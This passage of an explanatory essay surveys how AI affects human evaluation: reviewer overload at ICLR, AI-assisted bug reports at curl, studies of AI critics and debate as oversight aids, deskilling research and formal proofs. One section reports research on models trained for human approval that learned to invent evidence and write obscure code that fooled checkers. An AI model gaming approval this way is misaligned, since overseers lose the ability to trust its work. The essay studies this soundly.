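| Reviewers' confidence, out of 5 | 3.77 | 3.63 (2023) | 3.62 |

Reviews have become shorter since 2022, though in 2026 they were still longer than in 2019. Reviewers have also become less confident since 2019. Both changes might mean that reviewers are checking papers less carefully, but AI-written papers can hardly explain the fall in confidence. Nearly all of it had happened by the 2023 conference, and authors submitted their papers for that conference before ChatGPT came out. A more likely cause is that the field is growing fast and relies on newer reviewers.

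Word counts are also becoming a poor measure of effort, since AI can lengthen a review. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites estimates that reviewers used language models to substantially modify some of the text of conference reviews. It warns that ICLR's totals don't show that AI caused the growth in submissions, or that any particular reviewer had more to do. ICLR's official counts for 2026 are 76,139 reviews and 18,054 reviewers, an average of about 4.2 reviews each.

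Gan looked for evidence that automated checks were helping reviewers. About 12 percent of ICLR papers rest on mathematical proofs, which Gan assumes a person has to judge. About 52 percent report results on standard tests, which someone could in principle check by rerunning the code. If machines were doing this, the quality of reviewing should have declined less for the second group. Gan measured how well reviewers recognised good work by the correlation between a paper's review scores and its later citations. Between the 2019–2023 conferences and those of 2024–2025, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.38 for proof papers and from 0.56 to 0.37 for test papers.

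The fall itself means little, because recent papers have had less time to collect citations, but the two groups fell together. Gan attributes this to ICLR not rerunning authors' code, which leaves *m* close to zero for both. Machines can take over a check from reviewers only if someone sets up a system to run it.

### When the reports are good

Maintainers, the programmers who look after open-source software, often have far less help than companies or conferences do. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free tool for transferring data that has billions of installations. The project used to pay people who found security holes in curl. AI made it easy to write convincing reports of holes that didn't exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) shows one report that described a function that wasn't in the software and a crash that never happened.

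Stenberg tried several ways to stop the flood of reports, according to the news site LWN. Reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026). Some described real bugs, but none described a security hole. The project stopped paying for reports that month.

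*New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, describes how accurate AI-assisted reports then replaced the worthless ones and arrived in even greater numbers, faster than curl's maintainers could comfortably handle. In 2025, curl received a report every 50 hours on average. The magazine's later article, *Nödrop*, puts the rate at about one a day, of which 15 to 16 percent were security holes and another 30 percent were lesser bugs.

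At that rate, about 30 reports arrive each month, of which roughly 5 are security holes, 9 are other bugs and 16 are neither. Stenberg says that each takes hours to days to assess and that the better ones take longer. If the average is one working day, assessing them all takes 30 working days a month, which is more than one person can do full-time. Once someone has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick.

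Better AI has increased the demand for human judgment here. Maintainers could dismiss an invented crash once they recognized it as fake. If a bug is real, someone has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it, which Stenberg says AI still does poorly.

Letting the reports wait is dangerous because attackers can use the same tools to find the same holes. The project also can't refuse reports just because AI helped write them. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring real security holes would leave curl's users vulnerable. The project already uses AI to review its own code. More people would help, but the work is confidential and requires rare skills, and Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that curl mainly needs paying customers so that it can afford more people.

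Other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, report the same growth in good reports. But bad submissions haven't disappeared everywhere. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest. Maintainers of those projects named burnout as their top concern.

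Projects can also reduce how many contributions they receive. GitHub now lets maintainers limit who may open pull requests (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). This protects reviewers' time but may turn away a stranger with a good fix. Projects also still need to review work from people they already trust. In two recent attacks that Chiang describes, the malicious software came from trusted developers' accounts.

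## Whether AI makes people better judges

AI could also help the reviewers it has overloaded. An AI aid might let the espresso company's manager check twice as many memos just as accurately, or the same number more accurately. Her judgment would then be improving along with AI, which would weaken the claim that human judgment improves slowly (a). Researchers have tested several such aids by comparing how often people reach the right verdict with and without them.

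### Four kinds of help

An AI can help the manager judge the Polish memo in four ways while leaving the decision to her.

| Aid | What the AI might do | What the manager still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out flaws | Report that the café count includes bakeries | Confirm the flaw, decide whether it matters, and look for flaws the AI missed |
| Arguing both sides | Make the best case for entering Poland and the best case against | Decide which case is stronger, not just better written |
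| Breaking the work into parts | Split the sales forecast into the number of cafés, the share that will buy and the price | Check each part, and check that no part is missing |
| Turning a check into a test or proof | Write a program that compares every figure with its source | Make sure the program checks what she cares about |

Smaller parts are easier to check, but the small chances of error in each add up. If a forecast has 20 parts and the manager is 99 percent sure of each, the chance that all of them are right is only 82 percent, assuming the errors are unrelated. The AI may also leave servicing costs off the list of parts, and she could check every part listed without noticing the omission.

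### Pointing out flaws

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in the code and describe them, so each piece had at least one known flaw. Human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did.

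Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. The edited critiques were more thorough than critiques people wrote alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

CriticGPT also looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated flawless. When people rechecked answers in which it had reported a problem, they found 24 percent to be substantially worse than first rated, compared with 6 percent when they rechecked answers without a critique. The gap reflects CriticGPT's selection of suspicious answers as well as any improvement in people's reviewing. At these rates, a reviewer with time to recheck 100 answers would find about 24 bad ones with CriticGPT and about 6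 without it.

The pieces of code were short, and the hidden bugs differed from the ones AI makes by itself. McAleese and colleagues expect AI critics to keep improving while human intelligence stays the same. If they are right, people who use critics could keep getting better at judging, as long as they can still tell real flaws from invented ones.

#### Feedback for 20,000 reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial at the ICLR conference, whose reviewers have had to handle a surge in papers. The trial randomly selected half of the 44,831 reviews for the 2025 conference. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each selected review along with the paper and privately suggested improvements, which the reviewer could ignore. The feedback took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

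Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews from reviewers who had adopted most of their suggestions. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the revised one in 89 cases. Across everyone selected for feedback, however, including those who ignored it, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

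The trial mostly tested whether reviewers could explain their judgments better. The system usually prompted them to make a vague complaint more specific, and its designers had instructed it not to suggest new points. It rarely flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, because it could do so only when the error was certain and it could quote the passage that proved it. Feedback had no significant effect on the average change in scores. Papers with at least one selected review were accepted 32.3 percent of the time and the others 30.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown whether the conference was accepting better papers.

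### Arguing both sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, so the judge would tend to side with the truth.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of debate, which had mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about stories they hadn't read. Debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. Without a hidden text, debate wasn't consistently better than having judges answer on their own.

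Later trials with human judges have been more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate made people about 7 points more accurate on claims about COVID-19, while a single AI adviser made them about 1 point less accurate.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements before reading the debate and again afterwards. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser that argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

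The debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from coin flips, so part of its rise may have been a recovery from an unlucky start. It finished only about 8 points above that level, which would be a poor basis for a decision like the one about Poland.

Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. But combining answers takes several people's time for each decision, so a company short of reviewers would review fewer pieces of work, though more accurately.

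A company could save some of its experts' time by accepting verdicts from confident judges and sending only the rest to an expert. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. However, only 28 percent of verdicts would qualify.

#### One side or two

A single AI can also present both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people an AI's answers to eight hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

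| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Only the two-sided argument made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 53 to 47 percent, could easily be chance. People who saw the full reasoning gave the correct verdict just as often overall as those who saw the two-sided argument. The two-sided argument is therefore better mainly where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

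Any of these methods may become less effective as the AI under review gets stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests in four games in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the AI became more capable, though debate was the most successful at a given gap in ability between the AI and its overseer.

### When people and AI do worse than AI alone

Two large reviews have compared people who use AI with people alone and with AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI.

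Both reviews use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary (their standard deviation). If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

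AI therefore makes people better at the tasks, on average. But the results would have been better still if the experimenters had left each task entirely to the people or to the AI, whichever was better at it.

The second comparison is strict because it uses whichever of people or AI scored higher, while a company has to choose between them before it knows which is better. If the two are about equally good, one will score higher by chance, and the combination then has to beat a score inflated by chance. The 2026 figure is also based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

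For the 2026 review, AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and used a second AI from another model family to check more. That is probably the only practical way to keep such a large review up to date, but the checks could miss errors that both AIs make.

#### Who wins the disagreements

In the 2024 review, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

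Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one study. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 90 percent.

In nearly all of these experiments the person made the final decision, so their judgment mattered mainly when they disagreed with the AI. If people's mistakes on the hotel reviews were unrelated to the AI's, the two would have disagreed about 48 percent of the time, and the AI would have been right in 69 percent of those cases. To do as well as the AI overall, people also had to choose the correct answer in 69 percent of those cases. Their combined score with the AI implies that they did so in about 60 percent.

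Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for a manager who uses AI to help her judge a memo because she doesn't know the Polish market. She will probably judge the memo better than she would have alone, but she may also overrule the AI when it is right.

#### Radiologists who knew more than the AI

Experts can misuse AI too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was, with the patient's medical history, or with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

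The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own 18 percent closer to the AI's. Yet they became no more accurate on average and took 4 percent longer. Seeing the medical history, which the AI didn't have, did make them more accurate. So the radiologists could use information the AI lacked, but they didn't combine it well with the AI's estimates.

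Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that nothing was wrong, and worse when it was unsure. They also did worse with it when they had been confident on their own that there was no abnormality.

Agarwal and colleagues find that two mistakes explain the pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, which by itself would only have reduced the benefit of using the AI. But they also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

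Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray is six times as likely in those patients as in the rest. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the probability to 40 percent. If the AI then reports the same shadow, the probability is still 40 percent because the report adds no new evidence. A radiologist who counts it as new evidence multiplies the odds by six again and arrives at 80 percent.

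Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate. This would also save time, since nobody would have to read the cases sent to the AI. Even ideally combining the AI's estimate with a doctor's own judgment wouldn't have improved accuracy much. A doctor who did so would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent. These figures don't settle whether AI should make such decisions alone.

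Dividing a task between people and AI may also help. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not have been the cause. None of these trials directly tested whether breaking work into parts makes it easier to judge, though this comparison comes closest.

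### Learning when to trust an AI

People could avoid some of these losses if they learned from experience how reliable an AI is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much participants had come to trust the AI.

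When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people quickly learned how much to trust the AI. An AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that had been right persuaded them 38 percent of the time, and the one that had been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time. The AI generally didn't persuade people more easily of a true answer than of a false one, except when they had been confident in their own answer.

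The espresso company's manager can get this kind of feedback on café counts by checking a few against their sources, but she can't get it in time on advice about Poland. She could test the AI's advice by asking about past decisions whose results she knows, as long as it can't look those results up. But a good record on café counts might lead her to trust its advice on strategy too, even though that advice may be much worse.

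Giving people useful help is also harder when the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes this from two studies in which people judged the output of an AI they knew was correct most of the time but not always.

#### Training an AI to win approval

Companies often train AI models on people's ratings, which rewards a model for answers that look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people who check the answers. They trained small models with automatic scores designed to imitate human ratings, then gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program.

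The training made people approve the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. People also accepted wrong answers 24 points more often for questions about texts and 18 points more often for programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and write programs that were harder to read.

The result for texts is now doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut the texts so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers hadn't seen the texts. Neither the scoring model nor the model in training could tell which answer was right, so the model in training could improve its score only by sounding convincing.

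Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the two versions of the text experiment. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, although it had also cut off about 30 percent of its problems. They still accept that optimising for human approval rewards models for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. Their result suggests the danger is greatest when whoever scores the work can't tell whether it is right.

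### Tests that people don't have to repeat

A test can show that part of the work is right without anyone trusting the AI, but it covers only the cases someone thought to include. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, while the full set had about 34 per problem. Models trained to pass the two easiest tests learned to write programs that passed the people's tests but failed harder ones.

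An AI could write hundreds of tests in the time a person needs for two, but someone still has to decide what the program should do in each case. If the AI misunderstood the request, it may write a faulty program along with tests that the program passes anyway.

A formal proof can establish more than testing because it covers every possible case. Suppose a company wants a program that puts a list of customers in alphabetical order. Tests can try a thousand lists, but a proof can establish that the result will be in order for any list. The company must still correctly state what it wants. If it asks only that the result be in alphabetical order, a program that deletes every customer meets the requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The company must also require that the result contain the same customers as the original list.

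#### A proof that nobody has to check line by line

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, produced by an internal AI model. The conjecture held that any space that can be stretched and squashed into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, without tearing or gluing, can also be turned into one smoothly, without creating corners or creases. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) explains that an exotic sphere can be turned into an ordinary sphere, but not smoothly. OpenAI's main paper presents a construction of exotic spheres in four dimensions.

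The six papers total about 465 pages, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*. Specialists might need months to check that much new mathematics, but OpenAI also published a proof of the main result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

A Lean proof spells out every step. A small program, the same one for all Lean proofs, checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps under fixed rules of logic, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or whether a person or an AI wrote it. Anyone can rerun the check without understanding the argument.

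People must still confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant. In plain words, it has to say that there is a smooth four-dimensional space *M* such that:

- *M* can be continuously turned into the four-dimensional sphere and back
- *M* cannot be smoothly turned into it and back

Small mistakes would turn this into a different theorem. If someone had written seven dimensions instead of four, Lean could have accepted a correct proof of a result John Milnor discovered in 1956. Without the first condition, a four-dimensional doughnut would count as an example. If the definition of "smoothly" also required distances to stay the same, a slightly squashed sphere would count as one. To rule out such mistakes, someone who knows topology has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is far less work than reading 465 pages.

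The Lean proof covers only the central claim, and it takes a different route from the main paper. Mathematicians have to check the papers' other results in the usual way, including the claim that there are infinitely many different exotic spheres.

#### What a correct proof leaves open

Lean can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the mathematician who ran it didn't know of a solution. Checking the solutions in Lean would have confirmed that they were correct without revealing that they weren't new.

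Lean also cannot determine whether a proof is interesting. Ciprian Manolescu, a Stanford mathematician whose work the exotic-sphere papers partly build on, was enthusiastic because the proof contains new ideas, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). Judging what the proof offers other mathematicians took a reader who knows the field.

### Where such checks exist

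Formal checks work when people can state exactly what would make a result correct. They can do this in much of mathematics and for some properties of software, such as never losing a customer's record. Ordinary tests apply to more kinds of work but give weaker guarantees. They can confirm that a website loads, a column of figures adds up or a quotation appears in its source.

Other work can be checked only by what happens later, as with the advice to enter Poland, and some can't be checked even then. Most of the chest conditions in the study by Agarwal and colleagues have no definitive test, so a computer can't check those diagnoses against a known answer, and the researchers used the opinions of five specialists instead.

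When work can be checked formally, the time people need to verify it depends on the length of the statement being checked. A proof ten times as long takes them no more time if the statement stays the same. Their job then shifts from evaluating the work towards specifying what it should establish, since the main errors left to catch are in the statement.

Most office work combines parts that a program can check with parts that need human judgment. A manager who wants a memo on selling a machine to cafés in Poland can ask for one with every figure linked to its source and the forecast in a spreadsheet, so that a program can check the links and the arithmetic. If she spends three hours checking such a memo, two of them on figures, a perfect program would let her check three times as many. She would still spend an hour on each, judging questions such as whether a Polish café owner would buy the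 machine.

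## Whether people still learn to judge

People who can judge whether a Polish café owner would buy an espresso machine mostly learned by working on market analyses themselves. If agents do that work instead, companies save money now, but in ten or fifteen years few people may be able to tell whether the agents' work is good.

### Learning from mistakes

Catalini and colleagues argue that juniors who work beside experts learn which few variables matter and how much of the data they can ignore. Suppose the espresso company's senior analyst counted cafés herself in her first year and mistakenly included bakeries. Her boss sent the count back, and she has looked out for bakeries ever since. She also noticed which figures her boss never read.

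If an agent counts the cafés, the next junior doesn't make the mistake and may never learn to spot it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a similar case from Beane's research on surgical robots, which one expert controls from a console. Surgeons needed less help from their trainees, so the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, although some trainees found other ways to learn.

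### Why a shortage would come late

Gan describes this kind of learning with two equations. The first is about one person's skill at evaluating work:

skill next year = (1 − *d*) × skill this year + what the person learns from execution this year

Here *d* is the share of skill that fades each year. Suppose an analyst has 100 points of skill and *d* is 10 percent. If she gains 10 points from a year of execution, her skill stays at 100. If agents take over half of her execution and she learns half as much, her skill falls to 95 after a year, about 80 after five years and eventually 50.

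The equation counts only execution as practice. Taken literally, it implies that a senior employee who reviews memos all day gets steadily worse at reviewing them. That is hard to believe if she finds out which of her judgments were wrong.

The second equation is about the number of senior evaluators:

seniors next year = (1 − *q*) × seniors this year + *r* × juniors who started *L* years ago

In a profession, a share *q* of seniors leave each year, and a share *r* of new juniors become senior after *L* years. Suppose there are 1,000 seniors and 33 leave each year. Every year 66 juniors start, and half of them become senior ten years later, so the number of seniors is stable. Then AI leads companies to halve junior hiring, to 33 a year.

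| Years after the cut | Juniors starting each year | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 33 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 33 | 857 |
| 30 | 33 | 756 |
| Eventually | 33 | 500 |

The number of seniors stays the same for ten years, then falls slowly because most seniors started before the cut. If companies noticed the shortage in year 20 and restored hiring at once, the number would still fall to 756 by year 30, when the new juniors become senior. A cut that lasted only three years would do much less harm, reducing the number of seniors by about 48.

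This fall in numbers follows from any model in which juniors become seniors. Gan's more distinctive prediction is that the remaining seniors will also be less skilled, because they had less practice. If the 857 seniors in year 20 were each 10 percent less skilled, the profession's total capacity to evaluate would be 23 percent below its old level.

Gan tries lags of 6, 10 and 15 years. If juniors began to lose practice in 2022, the first effects on senior staff would appear between 2028 and 2037. Those dates follow from the assumed lags and aren't estimates from data.

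### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues call the same problem the Missing Junior Loop. Companies give juniors' routine work to cheaper agents, which removes the practice that would have produced their future experts. A company saves the junior's salary immediately, but the shortage of experts comes years later and may affect a different employer.

Their equation for learning includes education and simulated practice as well as work. Leaving out a constant and the fading of old experience, it is

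new experience = (education)ᵞ × (work + *σ* × simulated practice)¹⁻ᵞ

where each activity is measured in time, γ is the importance of theory and *σ* is how much an hour of simulated practice teaches compared with an hour of real work. Suppose γ is one half and a junior's hands-on work falls from 16 hours a week to 4. She then gains experience half as fast. If simulated practice teaches half as much per hour as real work, 24 hours of it a week would make up the loss.

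Four times as much education would also make up the loss. Catalini and colleagues write that in many high-stakes jobs no amount of education can fully replace practice, but in their equation this holds only if practice disappears completely.

### Learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a software library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes for both tasks and instructions to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

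The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which are the closest to evaluation. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to resolve those errors themselves.

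They also watched recordings of people using the assistant and found large differences:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
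| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have scored well with any tool. Programmers were assigned at random to work with or without AI, so that comparison avoids the self-selection problem. But it covers about an hour of learning, and the programmers had little reason to remember Trio afterwards. People who needed Trio for their jobs might have caught up within weeks.

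Coding agents leave even less for the user to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. Among students who had built equally accurate games, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them.

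With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as the experts', but they understood less of it. An employer who looks only at the finished work may therefore not notice that a junior isn't learning. But the experiment tested how well students understood one program, not whether they had become better programmers.

Convenience probably makes the problem worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help on request, then without it again. The 2026 paper reports that people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and that those who asked did worse once it was removed. Some may have asked because they found the puzzles hard, which would explain part of the difference.

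### Doctors who had grown used to AI

AI could also erode skills that people already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 of these examinations.

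In the three months before the clinics introduced the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they performed without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

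The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

The results with AI add to this doubt. Doctors who used the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it, although earlier trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, even with the software, or the later patients had fewer of them.

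A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) later reported a larger trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

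| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group had clearly gained or lost skill afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change after accounting for who did the examinations. The 36.3 percent looks like a lasting gain only because the doctors who found the fewest growths performed few examinations in the last phase.

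In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31 percent. The confidence intervals from Norway include falls of up to 24 percent among experienced doctors and 21 percent among the others, so a loss as large as Poland's is unlikely there, but a smaller one is possible. The comparison is rough because the trials counted different growths. Neither trial had a control group of doctors who never used AI.

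### When people get better

Whether AI helps people learn seems to depend mainly on whether they still do the thinking. Yao describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in high school mathematics. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48 percent higher grades on practice problems but 17 percent lower grades on exams taken without AI. Students with a tutor that gave hints also did better in practice, but their exam grades neither fell nor rose. Because the students didn't choose their tool, the trial is stronger evidence for the value of effort than the patterns among the Trio users.

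Fast feedback also matters. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Eleven points would raise a player's expected score against a former equal from 50 to 51.6 percent, and ten years of such gains would raise it to about 65 percent. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move and soon finds out whether it was a mistake. Players also know they will have to play without the computer in tournaments.

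The espresso company could imitate this with its past decisions. A junior could read what the company knew before it entered Slovakia, recommend whether to go ahead, and learn the same afternoon how the launch turned out. In a month, she would get more feedback than the manager gets in ten years of real launches. However, she can't learn from old cases about risks the company has never faced.

Explanations and good examples may help most when people know enough to use them. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

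People can also learn from an assistant that wasn't designed to teach. Yao describes research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on call-centre staff who used an AI assistant. When it broke down, they still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, though their extra experience by then might explain some of the gain.

#### Practice that looks the same

Yao looks for both kinds of learning in records of 10,419 people who used Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. Because the records don't show who used AI, Yao looks for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

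Among most users, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly after ChatGPT came out. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6 percent of the average gain. People who had reached either of two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person showed no clear slowdown. At one of these competitions, teams whose members had shifted further towards AI-style practice scored somewhat higher, though the evidence for this is weak.

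One explanation for the higher scores is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep out people who let AI do their practice for them. But a programmer who solves more problems on the first attempt may have become better, which would also explain the scores. The data fit the idea that AI helps some people learn and holds others back, but they can't establish it.

### Are companies hiring fewer juniors?

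If AI is eliminating entry-level jobs, the first sign should be a fall in junior hiring. Gan cites payroll data analysed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other workers after late 2022. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

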